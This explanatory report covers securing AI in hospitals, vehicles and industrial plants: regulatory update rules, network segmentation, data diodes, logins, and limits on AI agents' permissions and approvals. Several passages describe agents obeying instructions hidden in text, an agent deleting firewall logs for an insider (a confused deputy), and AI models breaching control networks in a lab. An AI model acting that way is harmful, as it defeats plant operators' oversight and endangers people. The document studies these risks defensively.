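One of the FDA's invented examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor's ability to detect unstable patients stays within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained model meets both conditions, so the manufacturer releases it without a new review. In another version, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new review before it can advertise this, because the plan included neither this claim nor tests for it.

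Adding a heat-sensing camera to skin-lesion software would also fall outside the plan, as would offering software meant for clinicians directly to patients. Even a planned change falls outside if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer makes the planned change but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so it probably needs a new review. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new review.

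A manufacturer isn't required to have a plan. Adding one to a device already on sale requires a new submission, FDA staff said in a January 2025 webinar on the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025). They also confirmed that continuously updated models are eligible, and suggested that manufacturers set clear limits on what automatic updates can change.

The 2024 guidance covers some security risks as well. It includes questions about how manufacturers will prevent malicious additions to or deletions from their data, whether they have a plan for rolling back an update, and how they will check that alarms still work afterwards. It also gives drift as an example of a trigger for retraining.

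### Can an unforeseen security fix fit the plan?

Suppose the researcher publishes the faint pattern, and the tumour software's plan allows retraining only to reduce false alarms. The plan then doesn't cover retraining the model to resist the pattern.

The manufacturer may not need the plan for every fix. As with ordinary patches, a change that strengthens security and affects nothing else usually needs no new 510(k). The FDA also says that a software change that only restores the specifications of the most recently cleared device is unlikely to need one. This may help a manufacturer return to the cleared version if a later update introduced the weakness.

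Retraining is harder to fit into either exception because it almost always changes some of the model's ordinary answers, so the manufacturer can't easily argue that the fix affects only security. The FDA says that a change intended to significantly affect safety, for instance by mitigating a known risk, is likely to need a new 510(k), and this applies even if the retrained model passes all the tests.

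A manufacturer could prepare for this by describing the test a retrained model must pass instead of the attack. Its plan might allow retraining on deliberately altered scans if the new version finds at least 85% of tumours in a separate set of altered scans and loses no more than 1 percentage point of sensitivity on ordinary ones. These figures are invented, and none of the FDA's six sets of examples covers such a change. But the change seems worth proposing because it is specific and testable, as the FDA asks. The plan would still not cover an attack that requires a new type of input or a different way of testing.

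The way the FDA classifies changes by their effect on cybersecurity also suits learned models poorly. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, quotes the agency's examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, which include a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. Retraining can fit that description and still make a model much easier to fool. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns as well as the type of change, so a manufacturer that knows about the faint pattern shouldn't rely on the category.

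While a retrained model waits for review, the hospital can protect patients by narrowing the software's use or switching it off.

### UN Regulation 156 and the Waymo recall

Vehicle makers face different rules. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has been in force since January 2021 and covers software updates to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. The European Union, Japan and other countries use it when they approve new types of vehicle, but the United States does not. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation's purpose is to ensure that a vehicle's software continues to match what regulators approved.

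The manufacturer must have an update management system, and the vehicle must meet technical requirements. Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company, lists requirements to protect the delivery channel, verify that updates are genuine and intact, and protect a software identification number that inspectors can read from the vehicle. For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation and be able to recover if it fails. The manufacturer must also inform the user and prevent driving during an update that would make driving unsafe.

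These rules would stop a forged update or one that leaves a car with half-installed brake software. They don't set a standard for how well a new model has to recognise a road closure, so a car can still drive badly after an update arrives intact and installs correctly.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. The vehicles could enter a construction zone and continue at speed, because their software failed to recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The official record is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and amended on 2 July. It doesn't describe an attack.

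| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's safety committee reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until new operational measures are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
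| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it has found and dealt with the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation has the new software |

Waymo narrowed the permitted use within a day of the May incidents, but the new software took about four weeks to start reaching the cars. Going back to an older version probably wouldn't have helped, since Waymo estimated that all the recalled systems, produced from March 2022 onwards, had the defect. The April measures dealt with freeway closures and hadn't prevented the May incidents, in which the cars got in by driving between cones from the next lane.

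Waymo's new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that enters a zone. Its report includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the software still misses a zone or whether it drives worse elsewhere.

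NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, acknowledges the recall but doesn't approve the new software. It describes the remedy as still under development, although Waymo's amended report dates the first installations to 16 June. In an earlier recall, over cars that moved off too soon after stopping for school buses, every affected car already had the software fix when Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

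Waymo can act this quickly partly because it owns all the cars. It didn't have to notify any owners or dealers in June, and it could decide on its own to keep the whole fleet off freeways. A company that sells cars to the public has to reach thousands of owners, some of whom may put off the update or object to losing a feature they paid for.

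## Keeping AI systems separate from control equipment

Any connection that can deliver a new model to a plant can also let an intruder in. Old controllers carry out any well-formed command they receive, so their owners have to limit who can send commands. They do this mainly through segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them.

### Zones and the traffic between them

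Suppose the water plant has 54 devices on one undivided network, from the pump controller to the receptionist's computer. Any device can send a message to any other, which makes 1,431 possible pairs. If the receptionist opens an infected attachment, an attacker can use that computer to send commands to the pump controller. Yet the pump controller only needs to communicate with a few devices, such as the level sensor, the operator's screen and the historian.

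Engineers can put those few devices in one zone and the office computers in another, with a firewall between them. The firewall checks each message's source, destination and traffic type against a list of rules. The safest rules block everything except the connections the plant needs.

Some information still has to cross, because managers want to see how much water the plant pumped and a contractor may need to repair the control software from home. Plants add an intermediate network, often called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, with controls on both sides. Managers read a copy of the historian there. The contractor logs in to a jump host, a closely guarded computer in the DMZ, and connects to the plant from there. In their April 2026 guidance on zero trust, CISA and its partners strongly recommend jump hosts, partly because users must log in to the jump host before they can reach equipment that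 has no login of its own.

According to the same guidance, an IT department segments its network mainly to contain breaches and control who sees what, so it might give the finance department its own zone. In OT, segmentation protects a physical process, so the boundaries follow the equipment. A pump, its controller and its screen belong in the same zone because they have to keep working together. CISA and its partners want each zone to be able to run without outside networks, so that a failed billing server can't stop the pump. OT systems mostly send data out and accept as little incoming data as possible, while IT traffic commonly flows both ways.

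Many networks don't keep control or medical equipment separate from other devices. The security vendor Forescout analysed 47,700 network segments, averaging 54 devices each. Only 13% of the segments with OT devices contained nothing else, and the figure for medical devices was 6% (Muncaster, 2026, *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*). Some mixing may be harmless, but it gives an intruder more places to start. Poor segmentation also featured in the attacks on US water utilities that began in July. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that by October the attacks had affected hundreds of systems in at least 12 states, and that many of the devices were on the internet with no separation from other equipment.

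A network boundary may not delay an attacker for long. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models got from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The models met every objective in eight scenarios. A laboratory result can't show how often this would work in real plants, but a plant that needs an hour to notice an intruder and disconnect shouldn't rely on firewalls alone.

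### One-way links

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries, advises starting every connection from inside the plant, which leaves outsiders nothing to connect to. Traffic can still flow both ways, however. Once the historian has opened a connection to an outside server, that server can reply, and an intruder on it could send a reply that exploits a flaw in the historian's software. An intruder may also find a flaw in the firewall and change its rules.

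A data diode is a hardware link that can carry data in only one direction. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built one from about $70 of fibre-optic parts and covered the receiver's transmitting port with electrical tape. No fibre runs back to the sender, so a software flaw cannot make data flow in reverse. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, which is partly why most of them are in nuclear plants and government networks.

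The software is harder to get right than the hardware. In an ordinary file transfer, the receiver requests any missing pieces again, but a receiver behind a diode can't send requests. One common program completed only 93.89% of its transfers in Story and den Besten's tests. Almost all the losses occurred because the receiving program couldn't keep up with the incoming data. Sending everything twice helps, but losses often came in clusters, so it seems wise to leave a gap between the two copies. The sender also can't detect whether the receiver has crashed, so the receiving side needs an alarm for when data stop arriving.

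### How AI strains the boundaries

Developers of maintenance models want data from many sites because failures are rare. If a pump fails once every five years, a plant with one pump records one failure in that time, while a company with ten such plants records ten. But if one AI server has two-way connections to all ten plants, an intruder at one plant may be able to use the server to reach the other nine. If each plant only sends data out, the intruder may still take over the server but can't use it to get into the other plants.

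The pooled data also need protection. CISA and its partners say in their December 2025 guidance on AI that network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay valuable to attackers for years. A maintenance model may need vibration readings, but it rarely needs the network diagram, so the plant shouldn't send it one.

AI vendors often want remote access to check and adjust their models. Each separate vendor connection into the control network gives attackers another way in. NCSC recommends one shared, well-protected route through the DMZ, which staff switch on only when someone needs it. If a vendor needs two hours of access a month, leaving its connection on permanently exposes the plant for 365 times as long as necessary.

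Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor, and to insist on being able to turn the AI features off.

Cloud computing gives a plant more processing power than it could afford to install, and the vendor can update one copy of the model for all its customers. Cloud computing also adds delay and makes the plant depend on an internet connection. The data may end up in another country, whose government can compel the provider to act against the plant's interests.

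Separation is hardest to maintain when the AI can send commands back to the control equipment. *A Systematic Review of Digital Twin-Driven Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) describes a design in which a small neural network predicts faults and sends corrective commands directly to PLCs. The system also logs its predictions and the operators' feedback in a cloud database, which developers use to retrain the model. Even if the logs only travel outwards, the retrained model has to be sent back into the plant. An intruder who altered the cloud records could therefore influence later commands without entering the plant. The NCSC advises that analytics systems should monitor OT equipment but not send it commands.

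### Three places to put the AI

| | AI outside, with data pushed to it | AI on site, with no external link | AI that can write to controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the data | Sensors to historian, then out to a server or the cloud; advice goes to a person | Sensors to historian to a server in the plant; advice goes to the operator | Sensors to AI; commands go back to the controller |
| Attack path left open | False readings, altered advice and theft of the exported data | False readings, altered advice, infected updates, USB drives and technicians' laptops | Whatever can reach or mislead the AI can also move equipment |
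| If the link fails | Forecasts stop and the equipment carries on | An internet outage has no effect; an internal fault stops the advice | The controller has to carry on without the AI's commands |

CISA and its partners prefer pushing data out because it gives the AI no lasting access to the plant. The data can go to a cloud provider or to a server in the company's office. The office server keeps the data under the company's control, but the company's staff then have to patch the server and buy enough computing power.

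An AI server inside the plant doesn't need an internet connection, but it isn't fully isolated, because someone has to bring in new model files, often on a USB drive that can carry malicious software. CISA and its partners recommend encrypting data on such drives, checking digital signatures and limiting who may use them. For security software that normally connects to its maker's cloud, they suggest a staging server in the DMZ that downloads updates and passes them on. The same method would work for models, but it would give the plant an external link again.

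If the AI server shares a network zone with the pump controller, an intruder who takes over the server can send the controller commands, even though the model was only supposed to read data. Engineers can put the server in its own zone behind a read-only gateway. A data diode between the two zones would give stronger protection.

When an AI has to write to a controller, engineers should let it change as little as possible. CISA and its partners describe segmentation that sets read and write permissions for individual values in a programmable logic controller. The AI at the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi, for example, would need permission to change only the settings of two valves.

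A broken link is more serious in this arrangement. If the AI has just sped up a pump to meet a burst of demand, the pump may keep running too fast after the connection drops, so the controller needs a rule for returning to ordinary control by itself. Manual operation is a weak fallback during long outages. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports that only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

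### Predicting a generator failure 30 days ahead

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners describes a fictional company whose industrial generator keeps failing. The company wants an AI system to detect possible failures 30 days in advance. It hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise the equipment's overall effectiveness by 10%. The main risk it identifies is replacing parts too early. It also requires that false alarms be rare, that the collected data be secure and that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth.

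The example doesn't include a network layout, but a pattern that NCSC recommends for sharing OT data fits it well:

generator sensors → controller → plant historian → one-way link → copy of the historian in the DMZ → AI server → maintenance planner

The AI server, outside the control network, logs in to the copy of the historian and requests readings. It never contacts the original. When the server predicts a failure, the planner reviews the forecast and sends a technician to the generator. No network connection runs from the AI server to the controller.

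The 30-day goal makes this layout practical. If the link breaks for two days just as the first signs of a fault appear, the planner still gets about 28 days' notice, and the plant has time to resend the lost data. A device that must disconnect the generator within a fraction of a second can't wait for a message to travel this route, so it has to stay next to the generator and work without the AI.

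The guidance doesn't make clear whether the bandwidth limit applies to sensor data alone or to all traffic on the network. Suppose the plant network can carry 10 megabits per second, and the generator has 40 vibration sensors that each take 10,000 readings a second, with 16 bits per reading. The sensors produce 6.4 megabits per second, or 64% of capacity, which seems acceptable, but another 2 megabits per second of control traffic would bring the total to 84%. Applying the limit to the total is safer, because on a congested network a command to the generator may have to wait behind vibration data.

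The plant could send one second of readings per minute instead. That would reduce the sensor traffic to about 0.11 megabits per second and total traffic to about 21% of capacity. A worn bearing that takes weeks to fail should still show up in these samples, although a fault that appears only in brief bursts might not. Engineers would need to check this against records of past failures before throwing the other readings away.

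### Hospital scanners and vehicle gateways

One-way transfer is harder in hospitals because radiologists want to see the AI's findings next to the scan. The scanner sends its images to an archive, the AI server analyses a copy, and the results have to come back. The hospital can let the AI server add results to the archive but block it from contacting the scanner. If the link to the AI fails, radiologists can read the scans in their usual order. An attacker could still bypass the controls on the AI server by compromising another device in the scanner's zone, such as a medical image printer. Forescout (2026) listed these printers among the riskiest connected devices for the first time.

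In many cars, a small computer called a gateway separates the entertainment system and cellular modem from the networks that control the brakes and steering. It can pass the car's speed to the navigation screen while blocking a brake command in the other direction. A cloud model that predicts brake wear can use data the gateway sends out. But the AI in a robotaxi has to run inside the car and connect to the control networks, because it steers and must keep working in a tunnel with no signal. Software updates and remote advice also have to enter the car, so a data diode can't replace the gateway.

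### How much value does one-way transfer give up?

Restricting an AI system to monitoring reduces its value mainly when someone has to act quickly on its output. The generator company loses almost nothing, since a person would plan the repair anyway.

The ENEOS plant would lose more, because its AI moves the valves itself. With a one-way link, the AI could only recommend settings, and operators would have to type them in, 96 times a day if they did so every 15 minutes. The plant would probably still save some steam, but it wouldn't save the operators any work. Operators couldn't type fast enough for a process that needs a new setting every second.

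A plant that uses AI to control equipment can keep that AI inside the control network and send data out for analysis through a one-way link (a data diode). New versions of the model would come in occasionally, after testing. The need for AI control is therefore a good reason to keep some AI components inside the plant, but a much weaker reason to give the cloud a permanent route in. NCSC advises against using a pair of diodes for two-way communication if software on the plant's side has to process the untrusted incoming data, because an attacker can target that software.

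### What still gets through

With a diode in place, an intruder who fully controls the AI server still can't use that link to send the generator a command. But the diode doesn't check whether the outgoing readings are true, so a forged vibration reading reaches the AI as easily as a real one. It also doesn't keep the exported data secret. Military networks often use diodes in the opposite direction, so that data can enter a secret network but can't leave.

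People can also carry bad advice back into the plant. Suppose the AI predicts that the generator will fail in 20 days, and an intruder changes the forecast to 200 days. The planner postpones the repair and the generator breaks down, although nobody sent it a false command. An intruder could instead write a work order to raise the limit at which the generator shuts itself down. A technician who trusted the order would make the change by hand, on the protected side of the diode.

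The plant can require an engineer's approval for any change to protective settings, regardless of what is in the work order. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. A technician with a handheld vibration meter could find the worn bearing even if the AI forecasts that the generator is healthy, but only if the plant keeps some routine inspections that are scheduled independently of the AI.

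## Access, authentication and encryption under time limits

Plants and hospitals need to check people's identities without holding them up. For example, an engineer has to log in before approving a change to a generator's protective settings. A failed login on an office computer wastes a few minutes, but in a control room those minutes may be all the time an operator has to prevent an accident.

### How a login can block the right person

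An account lockout can keep an operator from the controls during an alarm, and an intruder could trigger the lockout deliberately. If the water plant locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, an intruder could keep the operator out almost continuously by entering five wrong passwords every 15 minutes, or 480 a day.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, warns that lockouts after wrong password guesses can deny service. It suggests a delay that grows with each wrong guess instead. In its example, an attacker needs 34 minutes to try 20 passwords, while someone who mistypes once or twice hardly notices the delay. If a device does lock, it can let a person standing next to it lift the lockout.

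Multifactor login requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. The phone may have no signal in a pump house. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists gloves, safety glasses and industrial chemicals as complications for fingerprint and face recognition in plants.

If the server that checks logins is on the office network and the plant disconnects from that network during an attack, staff may be unable to log in to the plant's computers just when they need them. CISA and its partners advise against connecting the office and plant login systems directly, mainly because an intruder could use stolen office passwords to get into the plant's systems.

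NIST warns that when someone other than an operator logs in to an OT computer, office rules attached to that person's account, such as automatic logoff, may unintentionally take effect on the machine. The IT department can prevent this by keeping a list of exempt computers. Hospitals face a similar problem if a ward computer logs out during a resuscitation and a doctor has to type a password to see the patient's allergies.

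Machines also have to prove their identity. They usually do this with a digital certificate, a file that links a device to its public key until a set date. If a gateway's certificate expires and other devices refuse to connect to it, the operator's screen may go blank even though no equipment has failed. According to Help Net Security, operators told CISA they feared that expired certificates would block safety messages, and it was often unclear who had to renew them. In *Secure by Demand*, CISA recommends products whose certificates "fail loudly" on expiry but allow critical processes to continue.

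### Emergency accounts and shared workstations

A break-glass account is an emergency account that staff use when the normal login is too slow or doesn't work. CISA and its partners call emergency access "non-negotiable" in operational technology (OT). They recommend written procedures and, where necessary, break-glass accounts that are time-limited and strictly audited.

The water plant could keep the account's password in a sealed envelope in the control room. An operator who opens the envelope can log in immediately, and the login alerts a supervisor but doesn't wait for a reply. The account stops working after four hours. The next day, the supervisor compares the recorded commands with the operator's description of the emergency and changes the password. The account has to work without the server that checks normal logins, since that server may have failed. The plant should also test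 the account during drills. If operators need it every week, the normal login is badly designed, and supervisors will soon ignore the alerts.

Operators on successive shifts often share one account so that nobody has to log out of a running process at handover. The log then shows only that "operator" changed the set point. The plant can use door records and the shift roster to narrow down who made the change, but these can't distinguish between people who were in the room at the same time. Former employees also know the shared password until someone changes it. CISA and its partners suggest a password vault, which stores shared passwords and makes them easier to change.

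A locked control room can serve as a second authentication factor, because a remote attacker can't enter it. NIST accepts that a plant may require multifactor login for remote access but only a user name and password inside a secured area. Even a password may be too much on the consoles of critical processes if it could delay an operator. NIST's rule on screen locks, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-11*, makes a similar exception where operators must respond immediately.

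Restricting physical access gives much less protection against malicious visitors, contractors and employees. A plant can therefore keep ordinary commands easy to give and protect the controller's program more strictly. CISA and its partners recommend requiring a second factor for changes to the programs of critical controllers. Some controllers also require staff to turn a key on the front panel before anyone can change the program, but this gives no protection if staff leave the key in the position that allows changes.

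These exceptions are tolerable only if someone checks how people use them. CISA and its partners want plants to record every session on a privileged account and send the records out of the OT network over a one-way link. An intruder who gets in through the emergency account then can't use that link to delete the records. Auditing won't stop a harmful command, but it makes repeated misuse harder to hide.

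### Why signing usually matters more than secrecy

Forged messages are usually more dangerous to a plant than stolen ones. In a February 2026 report quoted by MeriTalk, CISA warned that attackers on an insecure network can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit".

Message signing protects against both, and works like the signature on a model file. Each message also needs a counter or time stamp; otherwise an intruder could record a valid "start pump" command and send it again later. Two devices can share one secret key, which takes far less computing than a full digital signature, but then the signature can't prove which of the two sent the message.

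Signing a message leaves it readable, so the plant's monitoring equipment can still inspect it. Encryption hides the contents from intruders but also from that equipment, a drawback that Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) describes.

CISA and its partners consider signing generally safer than full encryption in operational technology (OT), partly because an expired certificate won't halt operations if the messages are still readable. But operations will continue only if engineers have set the receiving device to accept messages signed with an expired certificate. A sensible setting would accept these messages and raise an alarm, but still reject any message with a wrong signature. A stolen key could then remain useful past its expiry date, so someone still has to renew the certificate promptly.

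Plants need encryption for passwords and for the exchange of secret keys. CISA and its partners also want encryption for all traffic into and out of the control network, especially over a telephone company's lines or to a vendor. Within the control network, they see more value in hiding memory addresses and command types, which show what operators are trying to do, than in hiding readings that change every second. Hospitals need to sign scans to show they are genuine and encrypt them to protect the patient's right to privacy.

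### A timing budget for a 100-millisecond cycle

Checking a signature takes time, and some control messages must arrive very quickly. According to Industrial News, IEC 61850, a communication standard for electrical substations, sets an end-to-end limit of 3 milliseconds. A signature check that takes 1 millisecond would use a third of that.

Most processes are slower. Suppose an AI component adjusts a valve and must deliver a new command every 100 milliseconds. All the times in this table are invented.

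| Step | Typical time (ms) | Slowest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor takes a reading | 10 | 12 |
| The network carries the reading to the model and the command back | 8 | 40 |
| Devices check the signatures on both messages | 2 | 6 |
| The model calculates its answer | 35 | 60 |
| The valve starts to move | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 143 |

The typical total leaves 25 milliseconds to spare, but the slowest total is 43 milliseconds too long. The steps will rarely all be slow at once, but the command is late even if only the network takes its slowest time, because the total is then 107 milliseconds.

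Turning off the signature checks would cut the slowest total to 137 milliseconds, which is still too long, and would let anyone on the network forge a command. Engineers would do better to run a smaller model on a computer next to the valve. If that reduced the slowest network time to 5 milliseconds and the slowest calculation to 40, the slowest total would be 88 milliseconds with the checks still on.

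The average is a poor guide because it barely reflects rare delays. The valve needs 864,000 commands a day. If one in 10,000 takes 143 milliseconds and the rest take 75, the average is 75.007 milliseconds, but about 86 commands a day arrive late. A single late command may do no harm, since the valve can hold its position for another tenth of a second. But delays often cluster, because a congested network that delays one message will probably delay the next. Twenty late commands in a row would leave the valve without a new instruction for two seconds.

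Engineers have to time the actual equipment, with its security features on and its network busy, because neither the invented times nor the limit in a standard shows how fast a particular system is. Rare delays, like rare model errors, take a long test to find. The test has to run for about 30,000 cycles, or 50 minutes, to have a 95% chance of catching a random delay that affects one cycle in 10,000. An even longer test is better because it may also include the nightly backup or another job that slows the network.

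### AI agents as users

An AI agent also has to log in and get permission to act. Unlike a human user, it can send hundreds of requests a minute and may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads.

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They wrote the guidance for IT and refer readers to the December 2025 principles for AI governance in OT. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out most control of physical equipment. Their advice on permissions is still useful to a plant that uses agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks.

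Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys. If the water plant's maintenance agent used the planner's login, the log couldn't show which ordered a repair, and the plant couldn't block the agent without also blocking the planner. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners also ask for logs that distinguish the AI's identity from those of people and ordinary machines.

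Giving an agent its own identity doesn't stop someone from misusing its permissions. The May guidance describes an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't allowed to. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. At the water plant, a trainee might similarly ask an agent to raise the tank's set point. The software that carries out the request has to check the trainee's permissions as well as the agent's.

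Most agents in a plant need only read access. When one needs to change something, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". One agent could read manuals and emails, where an attacker might hide instructions, and fill in a short form with fixed fields. A second agent, with write permission, would accept only that form. The first agent could still fill in the form wrongly, but it couldn't invent a new kind of command.

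Commands should also be narrow. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on their experience with language-model agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They advise giving an agent one command for taking an image at a chosen location instead of separate commands for the motors, shutters and detector, which leaves the agent fewer ways to go wrong. Low-level access remains available as an exception for setup and fault-finding.

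In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), each production module in a factory has its own small server, which offers agents named skills that the machine can perform. When an agent requests a skill, the server calls the matching function on the machine.

Du and colleagues warn against relying on the agent to respect physical limits. If the equipment doesn't already enforce these limits, they want the software that carries out each command to do so. This software should also refuse commands to a busy device and limit how often the agent can send commands. Suppose each command can change the pump's speed by at most 2 percentage points. An agent that sends one command a second could still take the pump from zero to full speed in 50 seconds. With a limit of one command a minute, it would need 50 minutes, which gives an operator time to notice.

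An agent's write permission should expire when the job is done, just as a vendor's remote access should. The system also has to check the permission at every command, because otherwise an agent that passed an earlier check could keep acting after its permission had ended. CISA and its partners add that staff have to get temporary access promptly, or they will find unofficial ways around the process. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also bar agents from changing their own permissions.

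### What authority agents have had in trials

The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. A mistake that interrupts its beam usually causes a delay of at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that ran an experiment there. A user asked it in plain English to move a set of magnets through their range and measure the effect on the beam. The agent found the right settings among the control system's more than 230,000 variables, wrote the program and ran it.

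The agent could only read data by default, and an operator had to approve any write access. Users logged in under their own names, and the system recorded every run. Preparing the experiment took minutes instead of hours, and the experiment itself took about an hour. The request was for 30 positions in each direction, or about 60 settings per magnet. The operator seems to have approved the program as a whole, which meant judging whether the code was safe, a harder task than judging one movement.

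Industrial trials have given AI anything from no control to a great deal of it.

At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, an AI system warns operators about developing problems in a unit that processes heavy oil, and the operators decide what to do. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that one of the refinery's engineers presented the project at a conference held by Honeywell, the system's supplier. BIC Magazine reports that the system forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. Five events are too few to show how reliable it is.

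AI agents have more authority at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control part of the process. Yokogawa trained them on a simulation, then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. According to the two companies' initial results, reported in Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (a chemical that cleans the gas) and needed fewer manual interventions.

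*Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) reports that an agent at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates, found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". Honeywell supplied both the agent and the article, so it has an obvious interest in that description. If the description is accurate, the agent had much more authority than the one at the Advanced Light Source, in a place where mistakes could be far more dangerous.

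### When human approval fails

An approval step protects a plant only if the operator has time to refuse and enough information to know when to. Indian Chemical News reports that Honeywell says its system can predict abnormal events 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. Suppose an agent then proposes to close a valve. The operator takes one minute to notice the request and three to check it against another sensor, and the pressure takes two more to fall. Those six minutes fit within a ten-minute warning but not a five-minute one. Like an average network delay, the 12-minute average warning at Port Arthur does not show the worst case, and the shortest warning matters most.

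Too many requests can also make approval meaningless. If an agent makes 40 requests an hour and each takes three minutes to check, the operator has two hours of checking to do every hour. Most operators would start approving requests without reading them.

More time won't help an operator who sees only the agent's explanation. If a forged reading has misled the agent, its explanation will probably sound reasonable and still be wrong. Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the actual command and show the current value, the proposed value, the permitted range and a reading from an independent sensor. Du and colleagues also warn that an approval the agent remembers can't replace the authorisation record, so the system has to look up the record itself.

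The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Actions that are hard to reverse are the obvious candidates. For frequent small adjustments, an operator could approve a range in advance, such as a tank level between 2.8 and 3.1 metres for the next shift, and let the agent act within it. CISA and its partners suggest bringing a person back in when the process crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor gives a different reading or when the system changes state.

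The plant also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. For most requests to change a setting, it is probably best to leave the setting alone and sound an alarm. This works at the water plant because the ordinary controller keeps running the pump. The same approach worked badly for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut, when some of them waited for an answer at a blocked junction.

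## Detecting attacks without causing shutdowns

Firewalls, logins and approval steps all fail sometimes, so a plant also needs a way to detect an intruder who gets past them. Offices usually rely on a security program on each computer, which can stop a suspicious process or disconnect the computer from the network without human approval. If the program does this by mistake in an office, an employee loses an hour's work, but on the computer behind the water plant's operator screen, the same mistake would leave the operator unable to monitor the tank.

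### Watching the network and the devices

Passive monitoring avoids the risks of active scanning by examining a copy of the network's traffic. A network switch can send the copy out of a spare port, or a small device called a tap can take it from the cable. CISA and its partners note in their April 2026 guidance on zero trust that a tap puts no load on the network and needs no changes to the switch.

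A computer that monitors unencrypted Modbus traffic can read every command, so it can raise an alarm if a laptop that has never controlled anything sends one to stop a pump. It can also check timing. If a level sensor's reports start arriving twice a second instead of the usual once, someone may be sending forged ones. This check works even without documentation of the message format. But network traffic doesn't show whether a reading is true, and it may not reveal an intruder who has logged in remotely until they send harmful commands.

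A device agent might reveal the intruder sooner. This security program, unrelated to an AI agent, runs on a computer and records its processes, files and logins. Most controllers can't run one, and standard products may not support an old version of Windows. Installing one can also void the manufacturer's warranty. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was for a device agent. For small devices, CISA and its partners suggest recording only processor and memory use, new processes and configuration changes, which should rarely vary on OT equipment.

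Device agents that block activity need tight limits. Intruders often use the plant's own programming tools, so an attack can look like ordinary engineering work. An agent that blocks those tools may stop an engineer in the middle of a repair.

### Learned baselines and written rules

Software can look for attacks by comparing the collected data with a learned baseline, a statistical model of normal behaviour. This suits plants because their traffic is repetitive. But the learning period has to cover every way the plant operates, or a routine job such as a quarterly filter flush may set off an alarm.

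Engineers can instead write rules for valid behaviour, for example that only the operator's screen may send commands to the pump controller. Rules need no training data and make it easy to see why an alarm went off, but they miss any attack that breaks none of them. CISA and its partners recommend both methods, with fixed rules for rare but drastic events such as a command that disables a component.

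| Method | What it can reveal | What it may disrupt | Where it fails on old equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive monitoring | Who sends which commands, and how often | Almost nothing | Cables with no tap; undocumented protocols |
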